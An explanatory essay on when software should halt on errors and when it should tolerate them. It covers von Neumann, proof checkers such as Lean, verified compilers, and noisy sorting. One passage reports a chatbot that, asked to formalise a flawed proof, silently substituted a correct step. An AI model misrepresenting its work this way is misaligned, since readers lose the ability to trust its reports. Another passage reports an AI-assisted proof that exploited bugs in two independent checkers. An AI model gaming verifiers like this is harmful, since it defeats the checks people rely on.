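# Fragile and robust systems: when software should stop on an error and when it should carry on

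## Two ways to treat an error

A system that meets an error can stop and show it, or carry on and limit the damage. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, rejects a whole file over one missing bracket, while a telephone line carries a conversation through a good deal of crackle. Engineers call the compiler brittle, or fragile, because a small error or a small departure from expected conditions makes it lose a large part of its function. A robust system continues to work acceptably under a stated class of errors or disturbances. Plenty of dependable software is brittle on purpose, since a system that carries on after a mistake can spread its effects far before anyone notices.

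The classic statement of the contrast is in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture by John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on early electronic computers. He said that organisms make their errors as inconspicuous and harmless as possible and correct them at leisure, if at all, while computer builders designed their machines to make errors "as conspicuous, as disastrous, as possible".

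His evidence from biology was an estimate that a human nervous system has about 10²⁰ nerve firings in a lifetime. The body deals with the malfunctions among them without significant outside help. Medical experience is less encouraging. Warren McCulloch, who spoke in the discussion afterwards, described psychiatrists as facing a machine that gives wrong answers and damages itself, with no blueprint to compare it against. Still, most bodies run for decades with faulty parts, which no computer of 1948 could do. Engineers then tried to catch every error as soon as it occurred and to find and replace the bad component, and people outside the machine did much of the searching.

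### Why the early computers stopped

Von Neumann's main reason is that the later steps of a computation build on the earlier ones, so a single error can ruin everything, though he put the share of steps that are critical in this way at nearly 30 per cent. A problem worth giving to a fast computer took about a million multiplications, and each multiplication of ten-digit numbers took about a thousand elementary steps, which made about a billion steps in all. A radar set of the time might also go through billions of reactions to produce one reading, but those reactions repeat the same measurement to lift the signal above the noise, so a bad one affects the total by roughly its own tiny share.

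He also expected that once a computer began to malfunction, it would get worse. A nerve cell's membrane closes again after an injury, but two pieces of metal that touch by accident can fuse permanently. One visible error was therefore likely to be a symptom of wider deterioration.

Faults were also easier to find if the machine stopped at the first error, before a second fault had time to develop. Engineers tested part of the machine, kept whichever part failed, and divided that again. If each test halves the number of candidates, fifteen rounds will find one bad switch among the roughly 20,000 in ENIAC, the US Army's vacuum-tube computer. But the method assumes a single fault. With two, both halves can fail the test, so the result doesn't show which half to rule out.

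Von Neumann called this "overcaution, generated by ignorance". He thought that a proper theory of automata would let engineers build larger machines without so much caution, and he later worked on part of that theory, in designs that get reliable results from unreliable components. Engineers mostly made the components better instead. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) points out that digital electronics now repeat their operations almost perfectly, which has moved the fragility from the hardware into the software. A faulty program has no worn part to replace, and it makes the same mistake on every machine that runs it.

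So "overcaution" seems only half right. The fear of creeping decay came from poor materials and poor theory, but one step would depend on another even if every switch were perfect, because that dependence is part of deduction and exact calculation.

### Chains, votes and digits

Take a deduction of 100 steps, each resting on the one before, and suppose that each step is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The whole deduction is correct only if every step is, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A reasoner who is right 99 times in 100 thus produces a flawed argument nearly two times in three. (The conclusion may still be true by luck, but the argument gives nobody a right to believe it.)

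Better parts help less than one might hope, because people use them to build longer chains of operations. In 1948, a telephone relay that failed once in a billion operations was considered excellent. Such a relay has about a 37% chance of completing a billion operations without failing, since (1 − 1/n)ⁿ is close to 1/e for any large n. Von Neumann estimated that a fast computer might need 10¹² operations for a typical problem, which would require an error rate well below one in 10¹².

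Suppose a check after each step of the 100-step deduction catches 99 in every 100 wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the reasoner redoes whatever it rejects. A wrong step then survives about once in 10,000 steps, and the whole chain comes out correct about 99% of the time. The reasoner still makes mistakes as often as before, but the check stops it from building on most of them. This is the argument for designs that fail loudly, or fail fast, which means they visibly stop or refuse as soon as they detect an error.

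Unlike the chain, which was far less reliable than any of its links, a majority vote can be far more reliable than any of its voters. Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Adding the binomial probabilities of 51 through 101 correct answers gives about a 0.98 chance that the majority is right, even though about 40 judges are wrong on average.

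The judges are a form of redundancy, which means extra parts, steps or information that let a system detect or outvote an error. They are useful because they judge independently. If 100 of them copy the remaining one, the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than a single judge. If instead one question in five contains a trap that fools every judge, and each judge is independently right 75% of the time on the rest, each still scores 60% overall but the majority scores 80%. Adding more judges would not raise that score, because voting cancels scattered errors but not shared ones. Voting also requires judges who are each right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority vote of 101 judges is right about 2% of the time.

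Von Neumann showed how the same number can be sent in a robust or a fragile form. A nerve reports pressure by the rate of its pulses, perhaps 125 a second for a high pressure and 71 for a lower one, so it is in effect counting. Sending a number around a million by counting takes about a million pulses, and losing one changes the result by one part in a million. Binary notation needs only about 20 digits for the same number, but an error in the leading digit shifts the value by 524,288. Binary is more fragile because each of its few digits carries more information. He concluded that safety from error generally reduces efficiency, and the simplest way he knew to gain some safety was to send the digital message several times.

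### What counts as an error

We can check a multiplication against the right answer, but to check a program we need a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do and what it may assume about its surroundings. McCulloch told the Pasadena audience that he envied von Neumann most for having a blueprint, from the beginning, of what the machine was supposed to do.

Von Neumann saw a limit to what blueprints could specify. A triangle with three straight sides is easy to describe, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their outlines, or are suggested only by shading. As the description grows to cover such cases, its boundaries become vague. Recognising triangles is also a minute part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another. Von Neumann thought the simplest description of that ability might be the connection pattern of the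 visual brain itself. If he was right, nobody can write a rule that flags every error of seeing, and a machine that halted at each departure from the rules people can write would be halted most of the time.

Tasks of this kind often take place in an open environment, such as a city street, where nobody can list every possible situation in advance. Engineers now tend to use models that learn from examples for these tasks. Such models are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it receives in use. A program given a malformed file may well crash, but a learned model given a strange photograph usually returns an answer in the same format as always. One remedy is abstention, which means declining to answer or asking for help when confidence is too low. Abstention works only to the extent that the confidence estimate remains accurate on strange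 inputs, where one would least like to rely on it.

### Stopping is one thing, reporting another

When a system encounters an error, it can stop or continue, and it can report the error or hide it. All four combinations occur, but people who call a system fragile often treat these two choices as one.

| | Reports the error | Hides the error |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | A compiler halts at a missing bracket and prints the line number. | A nightly backup job dies without a message, and nobody finds out until a disk fails. |
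| Continues | A car cuts its engine power after a sensor fault and lights a warning lamp. | A spreadsheet total skips a figure that someone entered as text, and comes out too low. |

The spreadsheet is an example of silent failure, a wrong result with no sign of an error. The car shows graceful degradation, which means that it continues with reduced but still useful function after a fault. Both are "robust" in the loose sense that they keep going, so that sense is a poor guide to whether a system handles errors well.

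Von Neumann supposed that an organism has some means of diagnosing its malfunctions and of correcting or blocking the faulty part. His phrase about inconspicuous errors is therefore not quite praise for silent failure, because the repair mechanism detects errors that an outside observer misses. When a designer says that a system "handles" errors quietly, it is worth asking whether anything inside the system detects them, or whether anyone responsible for it is told.

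Software can also handle a failed check in more than one way. Suppose the lock on an office door compares each card with a central list, and the connection to that list is down. The lock can fail closed and block every card. It can fail open and let people through without the check. Or it can fail stale and use its last working copy of the list, which will still admit an employee who lost their job that morning. The right choice depends on whether the danger outside normal hours is theft, which favors failing closed, or fire, which favors failing open.

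Designers would like a system to have a safe state, a condition it can enter on an error and remain in without causing harm. A lift can stand at a floor with its doors open. An airliner over the ocean has no safe state, so its designers cannot let it respond to trouble by switching off. Between these cases are systems that can crash without much harm because they restart in seconds, and they use crashing and restarting as a way to keep running.

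### Robust to what?

Alderson and Doyle call a *property* of a *system* robust if it is *invariant* under a *set of perturbations*. A claim of robustness has no definite content until someone specifies all four. The same system can keep a property under one set of perturbations and lose it under another. Spare parts, for instance, protect against failing parts but not against changes in the outside world, which Alderson and Doyle regard as the source of most of the complexity in advanced systems.

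John Doyle, a control theorist, had earlier worked with the physicist Jean Carlson on a small model of how robustness and fragility come to coexist. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes a forest on a square grid, 32 sites by 32 in its examples, where each site either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on a site, and if there is a tree there, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the average density of trees left standing. When trees are planted at random, the yield rises with planting density up to a critical point, where one connected cluster spans the forest, and then falls towards zero.

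Someone who knows where sparks tend to land can get a much higher yield by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks, close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. One of Carlson and Doyle's procedures plants trees one at a time, always on the site that most improves the expected yield. It reached yields above 0.9, at densities where a spark would burn nearly all of a randomly planted forest.

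A forest designed with firebreaks is vulnerable to events its design didn't allow for. A single tree in a firebreak can let fire spread into the next compartment. A change in where sparks fall can also defeat the design. If the firebreaks suit a concentrated pattern of sparks and the sparks start to fall evenly, the probability of a fire grows in proportion to its size, so large fires become more common than small ones. This is a simple example of distribution shift. A forest with randomly placed trees has neither weakness, but it burns badly with or without such changes. Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern in computer networks, which survive the loss of a router or a line but are extremely sensitive to bugs in their software. In *Complexity and robustness*, Carlson and Doyle (2002) place this "robust yet fragile" behaviour among the most important features of complexity and deny that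 it is an accident of evolution.

The toy forest's inventors say that it represents no particular system. It also doesn't show that high performance always brings fragility, since a designer can accept less than the peak yield in exchange for more protection. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, a 2002 reply, finds that a design that avoids total ruin is more robust than the one with the best average yield, even if the optimiser never makes a mistake. The forest does show that a good record against expected disturbances is no evidence of how a system will handle unexpected ones, and that the features responsible for that record may make unexpected disturbances worse.

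It is also easy to look for fragility in the wrong place. *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) found no highly connected hubs at the core of the published map of Abilene, a backbone network for American universities. The core was a sparse mesh of routers in 11 cities, and any router with a great many connections was at the edge, where its loss would have only local effects. This contradicted a popular theory that a few highly connected hubs hold the Internet together, so that it would survive random losses but not an attack on the hubs.

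Organisms also have weak points, despite von Neumann's admiration for them. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) ran a sensitivity analysis on three models of the machinery that controls cell division. The mechanisms they found to be fragile were ones that clinical cancer trials were already targeting. Doctors can exploit a tumour's fragility, so whether it counts as a defect depends on whose purposes one has in mind.

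The forest's firebreaks all depend on a forecast of the sparks. Steven Gribble, a computer scientist whose workshop paper Huang summarises, calls this approach "precognition", which means predicting the operating conditions and designing for them. He warns that a system that relies on precognition alone for robustness is prone to fragility. In an open environment the forecast is bound to be incomplete, so a designer has to decide what the system should do about an error nobody foresaw.

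### Five questions

For any particular system, the choice between stopping and carrying on turns on these:

1. Can the system detect the error? A policy of stopping on errors is empty without a way to recognise them, and that usually means a specification, or at least a second opinion that does not share the first one's mistakes.
2. Does the error spread? In a chain of deductions it contaminates everything downstream. In a count or an independent vote it shrinks to its own small share.
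3. Is there a safe state? If standing still does harm, then stopping is one more action with consequences, and the designer has to compare it with the others.
4. Who can repair the fault, and how fast? The engineers of 1948 could afford a machine that halted at every error because they were in the room with it.
5. What does a wrong result cost, compared with no result? A false proof is worse than no proof, since people will build on it. A garbled call for an ambulance is a great deal better than silence.

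## Proof checkers and verified programs

In mathematics, stopping at the first error is plainly the right policy. Classical logic, which nearly all mathematicians use, has no way to contain a contradiction. Suppose a library of proved results contains some statement P and also its negation, not-P. Any other statement Q then follows:

1. P is true, so "P or Q" is true, because an "or" needs only one true half.
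2. Not-P is also true, so P can't be the half that makes "P or Q" true.
3. Therefore Q.

Nothing here depends on what Q is about. It can be the claim that 7 is even, and a second run of the same argument proves that 7 is not even. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. One false lemma is normally enough to set it off, since mathematicians can usually prove the lemma's negation as well. (Paraconsistent logics give up one of these steps so that a contradiction stays local, but very few working mathematicians use them.)

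### A proof with one wrong step

A well-known false proof starts from two numbers, a and b, that both equal 1:

1. a = b
2. a² = ab (multiply both sides by a)
3. a² − b² = ab − b² (subtract b²)
4. (a − b)(a + b) = (a − b)b (factorise)
5. a + b = b (cancel a − b)
6. 2 = 1 (put the values back in)

Five of the six steps are valid, but step 5 divides both sides by a − b, which is zero. An examiner might still give five marks out of six, but the error invalidates the conclusion and anything that relies on it. If 2 = 1, then subtracting 1 from both sides gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by any number n gives n = 0, so all numbers are equal.

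A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Most recent work with AI uses one called Lean. Lean's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. In step 5 the factor is a − b, which is zero because a and b are equal, so Lean rejects the step and displays the unproved condition.

A proof checker rejects a nearly valid proof, even though a person may find it very useful. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 1993, had a gap that he and Richard Taylor took about a year to close. Most of the argument survived, but nobody was entitled to rely on the theorem until they had closed the gap.

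Lean can check proofs correctly even if most of its code has bugs. It has search procedures that fill in routine steps, and people or AI systems can add their own. The result is always a fully detailed proof, which a much smaller program, the kernel, checks step by step against fixed rules. If a bug in a search procedure produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. An author can still leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry" or assume an extra axiom, so a careful reader looks for both.

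The answers to all five questions favor stopping on an error. The kernel has an exact rule for every step, so it can detect errors. Errors spread without limit because any statement can be proved from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). Rejection is a safe state because a rejected proof does no harm, however long it is left. The author can repair the proof and try again within minutes. A false theorem does far more harm than a late one.

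### When the kernel is wrong

Concentrating trust in a kernel makes the kernel's bugs serious, and in 2026 people found several. The best known involves the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Machine Logic's blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it.

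The disproof was invalid because, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it relied on a mistake in how the kernel handled a certain kind of nested data type. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement that can be proved in Lean only if the system is inconsistent. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

Nanoda did not have the same bug, but according to the release notes from Lean (2026), Kumar had demonstrated that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in Nanoda. Two checkers with different bugs protect well against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger both bugs, but much less well against a person or program searching for a proof that exploits both.

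Six days before that fix, Lean (2026) had released another, for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where such a program could already cheat more directly. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a few lines of nonsense as a checked proof. The bug was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text.

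According to Machine Logic, people have also found such bugs in Isabelle, an older proof assistant, and in many others. One response is to verify the proof checker itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker for Lean that is written in Lean, so its developers can prove things about it. They have proved parts of the kernel correct, and the work has exposed one soundness bug.

### What verification buys

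The same method works on programs. A programmer writes a specification, then proves in a proof assistant that the program meets it. The best evidence on whether this reduces bugs in practice comes from compilers.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of testing compilers for the programming language C with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs, so they didn't need to know the correct output in advance. If two outputs differed, at least one of the compilers was wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually identified the faulty one.

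This works only if each test program has a single correct meaning, which is hard to ensure in C. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, where a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where it may choose among several options. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them. Each test program ends by printing a checksum of its variables, so a wrong value anywhere is likely to change the output.

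"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 new bugs reported to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and also silently produced wrong code. For example, one version of GCC compiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 so that it returned true. A compiler can therefore check users' programs very strictly without having comparable protection against its own bugs.

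One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found six bugs in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. One of them made CompCert get the comparison −1 ≤ 1 wrong by treating signed numbers as unsigned. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which lacked a limit on the size of one number. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, caught the bad output. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011 the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

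Random testing can't show that no bugs remain, and Csmith at the time didn't generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. CompCert also performs fewer optimisations than GCC, so it has fewer places to go wrong. The comparison between CompCert's proved and unproved parts is more convincing, because the same team wrote both and the same tests exercised both. The silent errors turned up in the unproved parts. Yang and colleagues add that a verified compiler is only as good as its specification. John Regehr, one of the four, later said that confidence in CompCert requires the formal descriptions of C and of the processor to be right.

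### Proofs that were right about the wrong surroundings

The specification matters more for a distributed system, in which several computers cooperate over a network, than for a compiler, which reads a file and writes a file. A distributed system has to cope with lost messages and machines that crash halfway through a task.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Over more than eight months, they read the code, deliberately disturbed the network and file system, and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the machines keep their copies of the data consistent, although protocols are notoriously hard to get right and mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

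| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it didn't. |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could approve an incorrect program if the operating system interrupted it. |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not rule out carrying out one request twice. |

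One of Chapar's bugs shows how a verified program can fail even though its proof is correct. The proof assumed a network that delivers each message reliably, but Chapar's servers exchanged updates by UDP, which may lose or duplicate messages. In the test, a client set a value to "NA" and then to "Request". A second client read "Request" and wrote "Reply". The network then delivered the "NA" update again, and the server overwrote "Request" with it. A third client could now see the reply but not the request it answered, which the proof was supposed to rule out.

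The bug in the verification tool is a more serious kind because it makes the checker fail open, approving programs when something interrupts it. A checker is useful because it fails closed, so every path through it, including crashes, must end in "not proved" unless the proof succeeded.

Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, as Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern agrees with CompCert's. Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines where proved code met unproved code, even though the proofs also assumed that much more code was correct, including whole operating systems. The verified systems still needed testing, but testers could concentrate on those few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for that code, and the tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

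### Guess freely, check strictly

A strict proof checker makes language models more useful for mathematics, even though they make plausible mistakes. A model can be wrong thousands of times with little harm, as long as somebody keeps only what passes. TechSpot describes how a pass-or-fail signal also lets a model learn from repeated attempts during training, and such a signal is much harder to arrange for creative writing or ethics.

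OpenAI used a version of this in August 2026. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports results on ten open problems from an internal version of its model Astra, at a cost of roughly $2,000 for the solutions. The search was done in ordinary mathematical prose, people and the model wrote up the arguments, and the model then translated each one into Lean, so the strict check came last. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a more capable model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

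A checker has to be more reliable when a model guesses freely. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 at some problem is a correct proof, and the checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 10,000. Out of ten million attempts, about 10,000 good proofs and 1,000 bad ones pass, so one accepted proof in 11 is wrong. On a harder problem, where one attempt in a million succeeds, ten good proofs pass along with the same 1,000 bad ones, so 99% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the statement is false, every accepted proof is wrong. Real kernels don't accept bad proofs at random like this, but freer guessing and harder problems still make small flaws more dangerous, such as the one that let through the Collatz "disproof".

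On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger batch from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

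The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. OpenAI attributes the discovery to its own audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. In either case, someone had to read the work to find the kind of error that a proof checker's kernel catches mechanically.

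Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the majority, which have no Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field and found only one with formal verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That seems right, because when a release mixes checked and unchecked proofs, readers are expected to give both the same attention, and few people can referee even one of them.

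The obstacle is partly the effort required. Epoch AI runs a benchmark of 68 open problems, with a default budget of $300 per problem for each AI system. It warns that formalising a breakthrough is essentially a separate project and may take enormous effort. OpenAI has promised to add more formalisations over time.

### A theorem that doesn't mean what it should

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check that this is the statement the author had in mind. Suppose an author wants to refute Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes and asks a model to prove, in Lean, that there are whole numbers x, y and z with x³ + y³ = z³. The model can do this with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The proof is valid, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because the author forgot to require that the numbers be positive.

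Lean's own conventions can also introduce mistakes. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula that looks right on the page can mean something else in Lean. These mistakes are especially hard to catch in open problems. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) maintain a collection of 2,615 problem statements in Lean, of which 1,029 are open conjectures. If the statement of a solved problem contains a mistake, anyone who tries to formalise the known proof is likely to notice it. An open conjecture has no known proof, so the first sign of a mistake may be a suspiciously easy solution.

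Another mismatch occurs when the statement is right but the checked argument isn't the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took that as confirmation of the original text would have been misled, because the chatbot had replaced the faulty step instead of translating it.

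They found similar gaps in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. The paper claims that bounds on m + 4 derivatives of a function are enough to control m derivatives of the solution to an equation. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds by different arguments. None of this makes the main theorem doubtful. Anders Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But no machine has checked the m + 4 bound, so a mathematician who borrows it from the paper can't rely on the Lean code to support it.

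Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a task that no program can always solve. This limit applies to methods that must work for every text. An expert can still read one theorem statement carefully and judge whether its translation is faithful. Because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, a formal proof leaves much less for a person to judge.

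### Can an AI system come with a proof?

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees from theorems and compilers to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

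The main objection is that such a proof holds only for the model. In a small example, Chapar's expert developers assumed the wrong kind of network while trying to prove their system correct, even though a computer network is far simpler than a hospital or a city street.

Dalrymple and colleagues' partial answer is that the world model need only be adequate for the specification, not complete, and that where feasible it should be cautious, allowing for more than will really happen. Suppose a factory robot must never strike anyone and needs half a second to stop. If people in the model approach at up to 2 metres per second, a verifier can prove the robot safe provided it starts to stop whenever someone comes within a metre of its reach. Somebody who runs at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in that half second, so the proof no longer applies. Raising the model's limit to 10 metres per second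 allows for nearly any runner, but the robot must then stop whenever someone comes within 5 metres, and in a busy workshop it may be stopped for most of the day.

Caution also works only for hazards that somebody has thought of. If the model leaves out falling loads, no margin on walking speed will protect people from a crate that slips from the gripper. A numerical guarantee can hide this limitation. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. They can then claim only that the overall chance of harm is at most about 1%, ten thousand times the proved figure. The proposal allows a verifier to use several world models at once, which helps if one of them is right, but in an open environment they may all be wrong.

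The objection seems decisive against a guarantee that a system will behave safely in general, but much weaker against guarantees about its parts. Engineers can specify exactly what a piece of control software must do, or which commands a robot may send to its motors, and a proof can then rule out whole classes of error, as it did in CompCert. Writing the proof also forces engineers to state their assumptions about the world in one place, where others can challenge them. The system can check some of those assumptions as it runs. For example, a robot can stop if it detects a person moving faster than the model allows. Stopping is a good response only when the system has a safe state, as a robot bolted to a factory floor does.

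## Sorting and voting with unreliable parts

A proof checker can stop at a wrong step because it has an exact rule for every step. Many other components have no such rule. A worn sensor, a person judging which of two essays is better, and a match between two teams all give answers in the usual form, whether right or wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong, the system can't stop at the errors, because it can't recognize a wrong answer on its own. Errors show up only when several answers disagree, so the designer has to collect extra answers.

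### A deck of cards and a faulty comparison

In *Beyond efficiency* (Ackley, 2013), David Ackley, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, wanted to show what software loses when its designers leave out that extra work. He sorted shuffled decks of 52 cards with three standard algorithms, all of which compare two cards at a time, and made the comparison give a random answer 10% of the time. He measured error by adding up each card's distance from its proper position. A perfectly sorted deck scores 0, a reversed deck scores 1,352, and a randomly shuffled deck averages about 900.

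Two of the algorithms, quicksort and merge sort, are fast and widely used. The third, bubble sort, makes repeated passes through the list and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. It is so slow on long lists that computer scientists treat it as a joke, but over 1,000 decks it was far more accurate than the other two. Ackley showed the averages in a bar chart. Beechly (2024) reran the test in *tensort* and reported average error scores of 202 for quicksort, 201 for merge sort and 4 for bubble sort. A deck with just two swapped pairs of neighbours can score 4.

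For example, suppose the list is 8 1 3 6 4 2 7 5, and the first comparison wrongly reports that 8 is smaller than 1, but every later comparison is right. Merge sort first sorts pairs, then merges the pairs into fours, then merges the fours. To merge two groups, it compares their first items, moves the smaller one to the output, and repeats.

| | Merge sort | Bubble sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 1 3 6 4 2 7 5 | 8 1 3 6 4 2 7 5 |
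| After round 1 | 8 1 / 3 6 / 2 4 / 5 7 | 8 1 3 4 2 6 5 7 |
| After round 2 | 3 6 8 1 / 2 4 5 7 | 1 3 4 2 6 5 7 8 |
| After round 3 | 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 1 | 1 3 2 4 5 6 7 8 |
| After round 4 | (finished) | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |

In merge sort, the 1 is stuck behind the 8 because merging compares only the front numbers of the groups. The 1 can't move until the 8 has moved, and the 8 moves after everything else. Merge sort never compares the 1 with anything again, and all eight numbers end up in the wrong place. Bubble sort compares the 8 and the 1 again at the start of its second pass and gets the right answer. By the end of that pass, the list is exactly what it would have been without the mistake. A wrong answer in the last pass would go uncorrected, but it would swap only two neighbours.

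Ackley's version of bubble sort makes 52 passes of 51 comparisons, or 2,652 in all, while merge sort needs at most 249 for the same deck. An efficient algorithm saves comparisons by skipping those whose results follow from earlier ones, but the skipped comparisons are the ones that could reveal a mistake in the earlier results.

The answers to the five questions here are nearly the opposite of those for a proof checker. The system can't detect a wrong comparison on its own. Whether the error spreads depends on the algorithm, so the designer has some control over it. Stopping does no harm, but it doesn't help because the next attempt will contain errors too. Nobody can repair the comparison during the run. A deck with two neighbouring cards swapped is nearly as good as a perfectly sorted one.

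### Slow algorithms that are also inaccurate

An earlier experiment had already shown that inefficiency alone does not make an algorithm robust. In *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009) added random noise to the numbers before each comparison, so that close values were the easiest to confuse. Bubble sort again beat merge sort and quicksort. But insertion sort, which takes one item at a time and slots it into the part already sorted, was slow and also inaccurate, since one wrong comparison can misplace many other items. Insertion sort also came last in a 2025 simulation on lists of 100 numbers, anirudhajith's *Which sorting algorithm is most robust to noisy comparisons?*

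The most accurate method that Elmenreich and colleagues tested was a round-robin tournament, which compares every pair once and ranks the items by their wins. For 52 cards that takes 1,326 comparisons, half as many as Ackley's bubble sort. No comparison in a round robin depends on the result of an earlier one, so a mistake only moves one win from one item to another.

Entropic Thoughts' *Bubble Sort Is Not Robust Either* offers a different explanation of Ackley's result, but it can't be right for his experiment. Many versions of bubble sort stop only after a complete pass finds nothing out of order, and the proposed explanation is that all the reliability comes from this final check. With the same check added, insertion sort had an average error of 0.16, against 1.84 for bubble sort. But Ackley's code has no such check and always runs all 52 passes, according to the post's own appendix.

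The check also takes many comparisons. The blog's comparisons were wrong 10% of the time, so a pass of 51 comparisons over a perfectly sorted deck finishes without a false alarm only about once in 215 attempts. Waiting for a clean pass therefore takes more than 10,000 comparisons on average. A strict check works well for proofs because the checker is almost never wrong, but with a checker this unreliable, most of the work goes into dealing with false alarms.

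### Von Neumann's voting machines

Four years after his lecture comparing computers with organisms, von Neumann worked out how to build a reliable machine from parts that fail at random (*Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, 1952). Unless the machine controls small errors, they accumulate until its output is worthless. His example is a memory cell that renews its contents on every cycle. If each renewal goes wrong 1% of the time, after 100 cycles the cell has only a 57% chance of holding the right value, little better than the 50% chance of a random guess.

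His remedy is to feed the same input to three copies of a machine and pass their outputs to a majority organ, a component that returns the value that at least two of its three inputs share. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote fails when two or three copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. This reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%, and an error rate of 1% to 0.03%.

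This assumes that the voter always works, but the voter is a component too. If it gives the wrong output with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

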